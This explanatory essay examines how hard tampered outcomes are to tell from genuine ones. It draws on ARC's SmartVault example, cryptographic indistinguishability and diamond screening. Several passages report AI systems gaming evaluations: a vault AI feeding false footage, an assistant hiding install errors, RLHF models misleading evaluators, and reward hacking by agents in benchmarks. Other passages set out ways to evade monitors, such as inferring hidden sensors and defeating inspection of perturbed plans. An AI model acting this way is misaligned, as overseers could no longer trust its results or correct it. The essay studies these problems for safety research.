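# Degrees of indistinguishability between tampered and genuine outcomes

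## Background: a vault, a camera and a convincing fake

A tampered outcome, or fake, looks the way we want because someone or something has interfered with the object, the instruments that report on it, or the person who looks at it. A genuine outcome looks the way we want because it is the way we want. A company's books may show a healthy balance because the money is in the bank or because a clerk has altered the ledger, and part of an auditor's job is to find out which. Fakes vary in how hard they are to detect. Some are exposed by the first careful inspection, others pass every inspection that anyone carries out, and we can at least describe a fake that would pass every inspection that anyone could ever carry out.

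AI safety researchers study this subject because people often train AI systems, or let them choose actions, by judging how good the results appear. An undetected fake is then judged as good as the real thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Later work has borrowed the report's example of a diamond in a vault.

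### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from theft. It has sensors that monitor the room and actuators, which are the locks and other machinery that act on the room. In the simplest version, the owner relies on a single sensor, a camera that films the diamond on its pedestal. The owner does not know how to operate all the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

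A plan is a sequence of actuator movements. The core of the AI system is a predictor, a model that takes recent camera footage and a candidate plan and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out the plan. People watch and rate predicted footage. The developers then train another model to imitate these ratings, so that people don't have to watch the footage for every candidate. A search procedure goes through many plans, and the vault carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

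A check is any procedure that takes evidence about an outcome and returns "genuine" or "fake". The vault as described has only one check, a person watching a forecast video.

A person can directly judge a simple plan, such as closing a door when a robber approaches, but many of the plans the search finds are far too long and intricate for that. Rating plans by the pictures of their results lets the vault use defences that no person would have thought of or could explain, which is the attraction of the design. It also means that the owner approves plans without understanding them.

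### How a search for good pictures finds a fake

Suppose a thief is on the way and the search has two plans left to compare. In the first, the vault drops a steel shutter, which stops the thief 90% of the time. Otherwise, the thief takes the diamond and the camera films an empty pedestal. In the second, the vault feeds yesterday's footage into the camera's output and does nothing to stop the thief, who takes the diamond. Raters who see a diamond on the pedestal are 95% sure that it is there and score the picture at 0.95. They score an empty pedestal at 0. The shutter therefore averages 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, and the false footage always scores 0.95. The search picks the false footage, even though the shutter would probably have saved the diamond.

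A plan that carried the diamond out through a hatch and left a glass copy on the pedestal would also have scored 0.95. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their exact values. Nobody asked for deception. The developers asked for plans whose pictures people would like, the predictor forecast the pictures correctly, and the raters honestly judged what they saw on the screen.

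One comment under ARC's announcement of the report gives a reason to expect the fake to beat the real thing in general, rather than only tie with it, which is that controlling what a camera shows is easier than controlling the rest of the world. A reply adds that corrupting a sensor stays about equally hard, while achieving the real goal gets harder as the task becomes more ambitious. This is an intuition about typical cases, and there are exceptions, since leaving a diamond alone when no one is trying to steal it takes less effort than faking it.

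Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a version of the point for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare pairs of results and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Write G(s) for the true worth of a course of events s, O(s) for what the rater observes of it, and B(s′ | O(s)) for the probability that the rater, having observed this much, gives to some course of events s′. The worth that the rater sees in s is then

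G_obs(s) = the sum, over every possible s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

If the same events always produce the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour that maximizes the average of G_obs rather than the average of G, which is what the rater cares about. For the false footage above, G is 0 and G_obs is 0.95. Lang and colleagues call this gap the overestimation error. They show that if the favoured behaviour falls short of the true optimum, it inflates its apparent performance, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or both.

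In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software for a user. The installation fails, and the assistant can send the error messages to a place where the operating system discards them. A user who sees no error cannot tell a system with no errors from one where the installation failed and the errors were hidden. If the user tends to assume the best, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In theory, a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about its surroundings would, on average, value its behaviour correctly without looking at any results. They call this case unrealistic, and it does not apply to the vault's owner, who cannot follow the plans.

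Something similar has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes experiments in which people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

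The white lines suggest an obvious response to the vault problem, which is to install more and better sensors. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, perhaps including cameras that film one another, but they don't want to rely on this approach. It may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and they think it dangerous for the owner to have to keep adding equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They look for help in the predictor, which must somehow account for the false footage in its calculations to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft. ARC calls this kind of information, which a model's predictions depend on but its outputs do not state, latent knowledge, and the report is about training a model to answer questions from it. A separate difficulty is whether such training would produce true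 answers or only the answers a person would give after watching the video.

### Object, instruments, observer

The glass copy and the false footage give the owner the same picture, but the first involves tampering with the object, which the camera then records accurately, while the second involves tampering with the instruments. This second category should also include the robot's manipulator, which blocked a useful view but left the camera intact, and cases where the "instrument" is a person, such as someone the owner might send to the vault to look and write a report. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the vault's AI, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

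A single fake can combine these routes. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in short Python programs. The vault is a list that at first contains a "Diamond". A protector and a robber each run some code on it, and three read-outs then give the greatest shine, the greatest hardness and a printed description of the contents. In one program, the protector's code rewrites two of the read-outs so that they always indicate a diamond, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber takes the diamond. The unaltered hardness read-out correctly measures the rock, so all three results are positive. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand, so these programs show what a combined fake looks like but are not evidence that an AI system would invent one.

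Interference with the observer, by contrast, affects a person's judgment. The object may be in plain view and the instruments may be working, but someone has misled, pressured or altered the person who looks. An earlier paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), makes a similar distinction for systems in which a computer program, the reward function, does the judging. It separates tampering with the information that reaches the program from tampering with the program itself or with the feedback that trains it. A decoy like the glass diamond doesn't clearly fit this classification, because the paper sets aside cases where a system merely exploits a flaw in how its reward is defined.

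Christiano and colleagues note that the vault's search is an instance of what Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization ("RF" for reward function), a design meant to stop a system from tampering with its own reward function. The vault scores every forecast by the standards of today's raters. A plan gains nothing by corrupting those raters next week, because next week's opinions do not affect the choice. The glass copy and the false footage still score well because they fool today's raters. The protection also lapses if the designers let people in the predicted future do the rating, as they might when a plan's results are too complex for anyone to judge now. Making those people easy to please could then take less effort than giving them what they want.

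Interference is not always hostile, since an AI can interfere with a sensor while serving the person who relies on it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a mathematical model of an AI assistant and the human it serves, each of whom may see only part of what is happening. It proves that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human acts optimally and the assistant has otherwise equivalent actions that leave the observations alone. Here, an outcome counts as tampered when the interference explains why things look as wanted.

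### What the diamond stands for

The SmartVault is a thought experiment that its inventors call a "simplified caricature". It is useful because whether the diamond is still in the room is a plain question. Its inventors care more about larger outcomes, above all "the people are safe". Suppose a powerful AI system ensures that people look safe and appear to lead the lives they want. Christiano and colleagues ask for the causal history of that appearance, the chain of events that explains it. In the expected history, the system met people's needs, the people went on living normally, and working sensors recorded this.

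Other sequences of events would produce the same recordings. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might point at a moving picture. The figures on film might be automata, or actors trained to seem happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each of these takes extra work by someone. A moving picture, for example, could show almost anything, so it would show people going about their day only if someone arranged it. The last case also blurs the line between object and observer because people, unlike a diamond, may well be among those who judge whether they are safe.

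The same pattern can occur without a camera or a thief. *REALab* (2020), a study of tampering by learning systems, gives the hypothetical example of an AI economist that improves the economic indicators while the real economy slumps. The measuring system is so large and complicated that its overseers cannot readily tell whether it still works as intended.

Christiano and colleagues consider only clear cases. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has clearly committed a robbery, even if nobody detects it. It would be much less clear that a robbery had taken place if somebody replaced the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

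### Kinds of fake, and two questions

Fakes of the object, the instruments or the observer can be crude or excellent, so how hard they are to catch needs a separate scale. A fake is exposed by closer inspection if it passes the routine check but fails a more thorough one that people do run. A fake is hidden in practice if it passes every check people run, but some possible check would expose it. Some of these fakes are also beyond feasible tests, because no one with realistic resources could find and run a test that distinguishes them from the genuine case. A fake is undetectable in principle if it passes every physically possible check, now and later.

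A better camera helps against some of these kinds of fakes but not others. Where to direct effort therefore depends on which kinds matter when powerful AI systems choose plans by how good the results look.

The other question is whether idealized verification would settle what a person values. Idealized verification is the judgment the person would reach after running every relevant check, without error and without limits of time or skill. The vault's owner presumably wants the diamond, and wants a favourable verdict only as a sign that it is there. One participant in the discussion under ARC's announcement holds that it is easy to construct cases in which the diamond has unambiguously stayed or gone, but no sequence of actions a human could take would reveal which.

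## What it means for two outcomes to be indistinguishable

Two sticks may look equally long from a distance, but up close anyone can see that one is longer. Katalin Farkas (2006) uses this example in *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance* to show that whether a person can tell two things apart depends on how she encounters them. It also depends on what evidence she may use, since a person who sees no difference between two lines may still have a reading from a precise instrument that shows one. The claim that two things are indistinguishable is therefore incomplete until we specify who is comparing them, by which checks, with what resources and by when.

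The vault's owner can't tell false footage from real, but someone who could read the predictor's latent knowledge might be able to. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) formally treat the problem of eliciting this knowledge.

The choice of checks matters even for a single observer. Farkas imagines a psychological experiment in which someone trustworthy tells the subject that she is about to hallucinate a teacup. The hallucination is perfect, so she cannot tell from the experience alone that there is no teacup, but she knows it from what she was told. Similarly, an accomplice's confession would expose the false footage in the vault even if the footage looked genuine. Listening to a confession counts as a check because the confession is evidence about the outcome.

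Farkas also gives the example of a shopper who wants upholstery to match her curtains. She takes a piece of the curtain with her, because nobody remembers a shade precisely enough to pick it out from a range of samples. The vault's owner usually judges one forecast video at a time, without a genuine recording of the same night to compare it with, so a fake that would fail a side-by-side comparison may pass.

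Cost and date matter because a check can't detect tampering today if nobody can afford it or it hasn't been invented yet. Waiting can help the owner if a better instrument arrives, but it can also rule out checks that had to be made at the time, such as having a guard in the vault watch for theft.

### Four sets of checks

For a given observer and date, let R be the set of routine checks and A the set of all checks that people actually run. Let F contain every check that someone could find and run with realistic resources, and P every check that is physically possible. Each set contains the one before it:

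R ⊆ A ⊆ F ⊆ P

The smallest set that contains a check exposing a fake determines what kind of fake it is.

| Smallest set with a check that exposes the fake | Kind of fake |
|---|---|
| R, routine checks | caught at once |
| A, checks people actually run | exposed by closer inspection |
| F, feasible checks | hidden in practice, but within reach of a feasible test |
| P, physically possible checks | hidden in practice and beyond feasible tests |
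| none | undetectable in principle |

"Hidden in practice" covers two rows, and each calls for a different response. If F contains an exposing check, someone can buy the instrument, think of the test, or decide to run a test that already exists. If only P contains one, no realistic amount of money or effort will help. An inspector can't tell from her own records which situation she is in, because in both, every check she has run has passed.

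F requires that someone could *find* the check as well as run it. A test for a fake might be quick to run but practically impossible to discover, just as a safe is quick to open only for someone who knows the combination. Tests for whether a number is prime bear on whether there are real cases of this.

R, A and F vary from one observer to another, so the same fake can be of different kinds for different observers. A forged signature may be hidden in practice from a shop assistant but exposed by closer inspection at a bank.

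### How good a test can be

So far, a check has either exposed a fake or failed to. Real checks make mistakes in both directions, and the usual way to score one is by its advantage:

advantage = Pr("genuine" | real) − Pr("genuine" | fake)

This is the rate at which the test returns "genuine" on real cases minus the rate at which it does so on fakes. A test that returns "genuine" for 90% of real cases and 20% of fakes has an advantage of 0.7. One that always returns "fake" catches every fake and has an advantage of 0. The owner who watches perfect false footage also has an advantage of 0, however confident she feels, because she accepts it exactly as often as she accepts real footage. (Cryptographers usually ignore the sign, since a test that is reliably wrong becomes useful once we reverse its answers.)

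For fixed evidence, such as one reading from one sensor, the largest advantage any test can have is the total variation distance, or TV, between the real readings and the fake ones. This limit holds even for tests that need unlimited computing. Wichs and Kiffer (2017) call it the statistical distance in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course on cryptography, and give an equivalent formula. The formula takes the difference between each possible reading's probability in the real case and in the fake case, ignoring the sign, then adds up these differences and halves the total.

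Suppose a sensor can read low, medium or high, with these probabilities:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fake | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the total variation distance (TV), which is half their sum, is 0.2. The best test returns "genuine" on low and medium readings and "fake" on high ones. It accepts 70% of real cases and 50% of fakes, and the difference between those rates is also 0.2.

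If real and fake cases are equally common, a test's accuracy is the average of its success rates on each. That average works out at one half plus half the advantage, so

best accuracy at even odds = (1 + TV) / 2

For the three-valued sensor this is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The inspector can only guess when the TV is 0, and she can be right every time when it is 1.

Fakes and genuine outcomes are often far from equally common. If 1% of the cases that reach the test with an advantage of 0.7 are fakes, only about 0.2% of the cases it accepts are fakes. If 90% are fakes, about two thirds of the accepted cases are fakes. A search that selects plans by how good their pictures look can increase the share of fakes, which makes a "genuine" verdict less reliable even though the test hasn't changed.

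Advantage also lets us assign a number to each of the nested sets. *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010), a set of lecture slides on cryptography, defines one distance as the largest advantage among tests that finish within a time limit, and another as the largest among all tests. We can do the same for R, A, F and P. Adding tests can't lower the maximum, so the distance between real and fake grows or stays the same as we move outwards. We still need to choose how large an advantage counts as exposing the fake, and an owner with one diamond may want a higher threshold than a factory that can accept discarding some good parts.

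TV is always relative to particular evidence. Between a safe diamond and a stolen one with perfect false footage, the distance is 0 for the camera picture but may be close to 1 for a hand reaching onto the pedestal. Enlarging or sharpening the footage would not help the owner, who needs different evidence, because the same processing applied to identical pictures yields identical results. Wichs and Kiffer prove the corresponding result for limited computing power: if no efficient test can separate two sources of data, then no efficient processing of the data will make them separable.

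These formulas assume that the same test runs in both cases. When the observer's condition changes along with the outcome, she may be able to tell the two cases apart when she is in one but not when she is in the other. Farkas points out that everything a dreamless sleeper knows is compatible with her being awake and looking at a teacup. But someone who is awake and looking at a teacup knows much that would be false if she were asleep. A single number for the distance between the two situations can't represent this asymmetry.

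### One reading and a thousand

Suppose a sensor's genuine readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Tampering raises the mean to 0.1 without changing the standard deviation, so the tampered readings follow N(0.1,1).

The two curves cross halfway between their means, at 0.05. The best test for one reading returns "genuine" below 0.05 and "fake" above it. If genuine and fake readings are equally likely, the test's accuracy is Φ(0.05), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) falls below x. That is about 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and TV is about 0.04.

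She can do much better by averaging. The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n, while the gap between the two means stays at 0.1. The best accuracy becomes Φ(0.05 × √n):

| Independent readings | Best accuracy at even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9999% |

Whether the inspector can detect this fake therefore depends on how many readings she can take. With one reading she can barely tell it from a genuine outcome, but with 10,000 she will almost certainly detect it.

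The gain from averaging depends on the readings being independent. A thousand copies of one reading contain no more information than the original. If a sensor has an unknown calibration error that affects every reading equally, averaging reduces the random noise but not the error, so the inspector may be unable to tell a shift of 0.1 from an ordinary fault.

If the tamperer removes the shift, so that tampered readings also follow N(0,1) and are independent in the same way, the formula gives Φ(0), or 50%, for every n, so more readings don't help. A small shift also gives a figure near 50% for one reading, but that figure rises with more readings. Even when the distributions are identical, the result applies only to this sensor, and a different instrument might detect the tampering immediately.

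### Three standards from cryptography

Cryptographers needed a precise meaning for "cannot tell apart" because a good cipher should make the encryptions of any two messages look alike to an eavesdropper. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, traces the modern notion to work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982, and credits Andrew Yao with stating it in full generality in the same year. There are three standards, from strictest to loosest:

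- Perfect indistinguishability means that the two distributions are identical, so TV is 0 and every test has an advantage of 0.
- Statistical indistinguishability means that the distributions may differ, but TV is negligible. Even a test with unlimited computing power gains almost nothing.
- Computational indistinguishability means that every *efficient* test has a negligible advantage. A slow enough test may separate the two almost perfectly.

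The technical meanings of "efficient" and "negligible" depend on a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n² is not.

Wichs and Kiffer explain why the loosest standard is needed. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which makes keys inconveniently long. Requiring only statistical closeness barely helps, because if the key is even one bit shorter than the message, some test has an advantage of at least 1/2. The test tries every key to see whether any of them decrypts the encrypted text to a candidate message. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so nobody could finish this test for long keys. Limiting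 the eavesdropper to efficient tests therefore allows practical ciphers.

A pseudorandom generator shows how much the statistical and computational standards can differ. It stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that efficient tests cannot distinguish from a random one. Suppose it stretches 128 bits into 256. It has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length, so a truly random string almost never matches one of them. With unlimited computation, a test could try every seed and be right almost every time, and the total variation distance (TV) is within 2⁻¹²⁸ of 1. At a trillion seeds a second, trying them all would take about 10 billion billion years, so if no shortcut exists, no feasible test can reliably tell the generator's output from a random string.

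A counting argument shows, without any unproven assumption, that some pairs of distributions are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. However, no efficient algorithm can produce the pairs this argument supplies, so they would be of no use to a forger, whose resources are also limited. Goldreich showed that efficiently producible pairs exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. Most cryptographers believe that pseudorandom generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

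The cryptographic definitions describe what happens as n grows without limit, but a vault's owner has a single vault of fixed size. Wichs and Kiffer mention an alternative that sets a definite time limit and a definite maximum advantage. They avoid it because the numbers depend on the type of computer and are awkward to choose, but judging a particular fake requires those numbers. The definitions also start from data that the tester already has, whereas a person inspecting a physical object can collect more. Identical camera footage meets the perfect standard, but the fake behind it is undetectable in principle only if no other possible evidence could distinguish the two cases.

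### Imitation diamonds

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes replacing the real diamond with a fake as one way to fool the vault's cameras. A jeweller who wants natural diamonds might routinely check stones with a thermal tester, a handheld probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat. Glass conducts heat far worse than diamond, so she would catch a glass imitation at once.

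Synthetic moissanite, a crystal of silicon carbide, is harder to detect. When manufacturers introduced it as a near-colourless gem in the 1990s, the thermal probes on the market registered it as diamond. But moissanite splits light in a way that diamond does not, so the edges between its facets look doubled under magnification, and a jeweller who looks for the doubling can identify the fake.

Someone may tamper with the evidence of authenticity too. *Synthetic Moissanite with Fraudulent GIA Inscription* (2020) describes a 1.02-carat stone that arrived for grading at the Gemological Institute of America (GIA) laboratory in Johannesburg with a forged GIA inscription. Standard tests showed that it was not a diamond, but a buyer who checked only the inscription would have accepted it.

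A laboratory-grown diamond is a real diamond, and is fake only to someone who wants a stone that formed in the earth. It is chemically and optically almost the same as a natural stone, and according to GIA, neither traditional observation nor old-style diamond detectors can tell them apart. Specialist laboratories can, using spectrometers and imaging instruments that reveal how the crystal grew. GemGuide's *Lab-Grown Diamond Screening* describes this expertise as virtually out of reach for an individual jeweller, in both budget and knowledge. The stone's origin is therefore hidden in practice from a jeweller who relies on her own tools, although she could have a laboratory test it. For the laboratory, the origin is exposed by closer inspection.

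A test's advantage depends on the fakes it is used against, as diamond screening shows. *Laboratory-Grown Diamonds* (Eaton-Magaña, Hardman and Odake, 2024) reports that 99.1% of natural colourless to near-colourless diamonds contain clusters of nitrogen that infrared light can detect, while comparable laboratory-grown stones have no detectable nitrogen. A test that returns "genuine" when it finds nitrogen would thus have an advantage of 0.991 against laboratory-grown stones. But it can't distinguish the few natural stones without detectable nitrogen from laboratory-grown ones, so most commercial screening devices return either "pass" or "refer", and a referred stone needs further examination. Some devices also wrongly pass cruder imitations that aren't diamond. Although the sets of checks are nested, a more sophisticated check therefore doesn't necessarily catch every fake that a simpler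 one does.

No instrument could distinguish an atom-for-atom copy of a natural diamond from the original by examining the stone. A witness or a factory record might still show that it was a copy. The copy would be undetectable in principle only if no trace of the copying remained anywhere, and then the two stones would differ only in their history.

| Stone | For the jeweller with her own tools | For a specialist laboratory |
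|---|---|---|
| Glass | caught at once | caught at once |
| Moissanite | exposed by closer inspection | caught at once |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | hidden in practice | exposed by closer inspection |
| Atom-for-atom copy with no surviving trace | undetectable in principle | undetectable in principle |

None of these stones has been shown to be a fake that no feasible test could detect. Showing this would require ruling out every test that people could realistically devise, which a record of failed attempts at detection cannot do.

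### When a fake changes kind

In March 1999, General Electric (GE) and the diamond company Lazare Kaplan International announced that they were selling natural diamonds whose colour GE had removed at high pressure and high temperature. According to *A History of Diamond Treatments* (Overton and Shigley, 2008), the first press release called the stones "indistinguishable" from natural diamonds. It did not specify who would be unable to tell them apart, using which checks, or for how long.

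The claim held up fairly well at first. IGS, a gemmology website, writes that no laboratory test could initially identify the treatment. GE agreed to engrave a mark on its stones, but the engraving was so shallow that people could remove it without noticeably reducing the stone's weight, and some did. By August 1999 GIA staff had examined 960 of the treated diamonds. Moses, Shigley and colleagues (1999) reported in *Observations on GE-Processed Diamonds* that the stones looked untreated, but that careful examination found subtle, unusual features in some.

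Spectroscopy then added better checks. *Spectroscopic Evidence of GE POL HPHT-Treated Natural Type IIA Diamonds* (2000) reported a particular defect, a nitrogen atom beside a gap in the crystal, in most of the treated stones but not all. No single feature was enough. Overton and Shigley say laboratories came to identify treated stones from the combination and relative strength of several defects. A diamond that GE had treated in early 1999 could thus go from hidden in practice to exposed by closer inspection without itself changing, because A had grown.

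Some researchers might have been able to catch the stones in March 1999. Overton and Shigley note that De Beers began some of the earliest relevant research in the 1980s, and that gemmological researchers were better prepared than the trade. A suitable test may have been in F well before it entered A.

Fakes can also become harder to detect over time. For years, a peak in the light emitted by silicon-related defects was a reliable sign of one common method of growing diamonds. Eaton-Magaña and colleagues found that the average strength of this signal fell about a hundredfold over ten years, and that a growing number of such stones show no detectable peak. Another popular sign, the afterglow of many laboratory-grown stones under ultraviolet light, fades or vanishes after a low dose of radiation. But newer imaging methods have revealed growth patterns that ultraviolet images did not show, and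 Eaton-Magaña and colleagues conclude that a combination of features can still settle a diamond's origin. An inspector who still used only the silicon test would miss more stones now than she did ten years ago.

### Chains of near matches

Indistinguishability, unlike identity, is not transitive in general. Even if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A may not be able to pass for C.

Farkas gives the example of thirty coloured patches that run from blue to purple in tiny steps. A person looking at them one at a time judges that each looks the same as the one before, yet she can easily tell the last patch from the first. In *Identity and Discrimination*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (1990) explains how this can happen. On his account, to discriminate between two things is to activate knowledge that they are distinct, and they are indiscriminable when the person cannot do so. Not knowing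 that two patches differ is weaker than knowing that they are the same. A person can therefore not know that A differs from B, or that B differs from C, and still know that A differs from C.

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that two colours are the same only if every colour that matches one also matches the other. A third colour can therefore be used to check for a difference that direct comparison missed. If A and B match, but C matches only B, then A and B are different colours.

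Some philosophers dispute the colour example. Farkas reports Howard Robinson's objection to the version in which people compare neighbouring patches side by side. The middle patch may look slightly different next to a bluer patch than next to a more purple one, so there may be no single appearance that links the two ends. Pelling, in *Conceptualism and The (Supposed) Non-Transitivity of Colour Indiscriminability*, discusses Delia Graff's argument that colour indiscriminability is transitive, a view he calls traditionally unpopular. Farkas responds by separating two relations. Having the same appearance is transitive, so the appearance must change somewhere in the series. But being unable to notice a difference is not transitive, because the viewer can't remember the previous shade precisely enough. Detecting fakes depends on whether people can notice a difference.

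The same thing happens in the sensor example, which involves no puzzle about appearances. N(0,1) and N(0.1,1) are nearly impossible to tell apart from one reading, and so are N(0.1,1) and N(0.2,1). After ten such steps, the best possible accuracy at telling the two ends apart from one reading is 69%, and after thirty it is 93%. Distances can add up along a chain, though the distance between the ends never exceeds the sum of the steps. The ends of an arbitrarily long chain are guaranteed to be indistinguishable only if the distance at each step is exactly 0.

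In cryptography, computational indistinguishability is transitive even though it allows small differences. Wichs and Kiffer prove that if X is computationally indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, then X is also computationally indistinguishable from Z, because the sum of two negligible quantities is still negligible. The proof requires that the advantage of anyone trying to tell the outcomes apart shrink towards zero as the security parameter n grows. Transitivity can fail for an inspector who ignores every difference below a fixed size, because two ignored differences can add up to one that exceeds it.

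People who keep updating their standard of comparison can miss gradual tampering. Suppose a vault guard compares each day's sensor reading with what was normal the day before, and an intruder shifts the readings by another 0.1 standard deviations each day. The guard has about a 52% chance of judging correctly on any given day, and after a month he may regard the tampered readings as normal. If he had compared the thirtieth day's reading with the original baseline, he could have judged with 93% accuracy from that reading alone.

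## Fakes that closer inspection exposes

The vault guard who compares each day's reading with the day before could catch the intruder by comparing it with the original baseline instead. That check takes a few minutes, and he could run it once a month. The harm from this kind of fake depends on how often people run the better check and whether they run it before the diamond is gone.

### More time

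The simplest way to inspect something more closely is to spend longer on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what people miss when their time is limited. They used RLHF to train language models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

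The researchers could grade these verdicts because slower checks had already established the correct answers. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had answered the reading questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. A reward model, like the vault's rating model, imitates people's ratings.

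| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterward it could pass all three to five of a student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote, but the fuller set of tests that came with the problem exposed it. It passed only 26.8% of those, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

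In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and doubted that ordinary training was responsible. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. The trained model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward little except how plausible an argument sounded.

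Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version that used general chat preferences, with the full passages restored and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. But when they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the original pattern did not return, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problems. They report that Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

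The original figures are still good evidence that people in a hurry accept many well-argued mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that standard training produces such mistakes, although Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Evidence kept out of reach

More time helps little if the evidence is false, as with perfectly faked footage. The owner can then check a held-out sensor, whose readings the predictor is not asked to forecast and people consult only when judging the result.

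Software researchers routinely use held-out checks. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes tasks with two scorers. An AI agent carries out the task on its own and can read, and sometimes edit, the first scorer. The second runs in an isolated part of the computer and recomputes the result from data the agent cannot reach. A high score on the first and a low score on the second suggest reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the intended work.

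*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. Two AI judges examined each run, including the files the agent read and wrote, its final program, and its scores on public and held-out data. The rate of reward hacking they found ranged from 21% of runs for an agent built on the model Kimi to 76% for one built on Claude Opus. A rule in the instructions about what counted as a valid solution cut the rate for GPT-5.4 from 62% to 38%, but for Claude Opus only from 79% to 73%. These rates come from tasks with planted shortcuts, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

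Hidden tests can also mislead. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by programming agents, found both hidden tests and AI judges useful. But a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may be an honest attempt at a task that the visible tests covered poorly. Some agents also cheated and still failed the visible tests, so an investigator who checks only the programs that pass will miss them. *EvilGenie* suggests using hidden tests as a first filter, since they cost less to run than AI judges.

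These checks depend on the experimenters' control of the computer. The vault's owner has less control over a building full of machinery that an AI operates. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) considers cameras, microphones and seismographs that the AI is never asked to predict. The AI might notice them anyway, or infer from the owner's past behaviour where she would put them. A model trained to match the judgments of a person who sees the extra readings could then learn to predict those readings too, and answer as she would. It wouldn't need to know exactly which sensors exist, because when in doubt it could assume that a sensor was there. (ARC also discusses predicted readings from hypothetical sensors that no one builds, which have problems of their own.)

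### Visits and experiments

If camera footage falsely shows a diamond in place, a visitor who reaches for the diamond will discover the fake at once. A glass copy may still fool her unless she brings a thermal tester. She must also reach the right room and get her own report out. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues describe, AI systems write the report in her place.

The owner could instead ask another AI to design an experiment that would prove her wrong, such as an X-ray of the pedestal. ARC points out that someone may have tampered with the instruments that record the experiment or the machinery that carries it out. The AI might also produce "evidence" of tampering by tampering with the vault itself. If it can do this in any vault, the evidence doesn't show whether anyone had tampered with this one beforehand.

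One possible remedy is to count steps, on the assumption that uncovering real tampering takes fewer steps than staging it. ARC gives a formula under which this assumption fails. Suppose tampering that takes an AI 10N + 100 steps can be uncovered in N steps. A 200-step job then takes only 10 steps to uncover, but a 3,100-step job takes 300. An AI could stage the 200-step job in an honest vault in fewer than 300 steps, so by this measure the heavily tampered vault would look safer than the honest one.

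Inspectors can also study slightly altered versions of a plan. For example, a plan that feeds yesterday's footage into the camera's output is close to one that feeds in a cartoon, which would reveal the tampering. ARC replies that some plans may be too brittle for this method. In its extreme example, the AI first installs a device that cuts the AI's power if any of its next 50,000 actions departs from a fixed sequence. Any altered plan would shut the AI down before it tampered with anything, so the inspectors would see nothing wrong.

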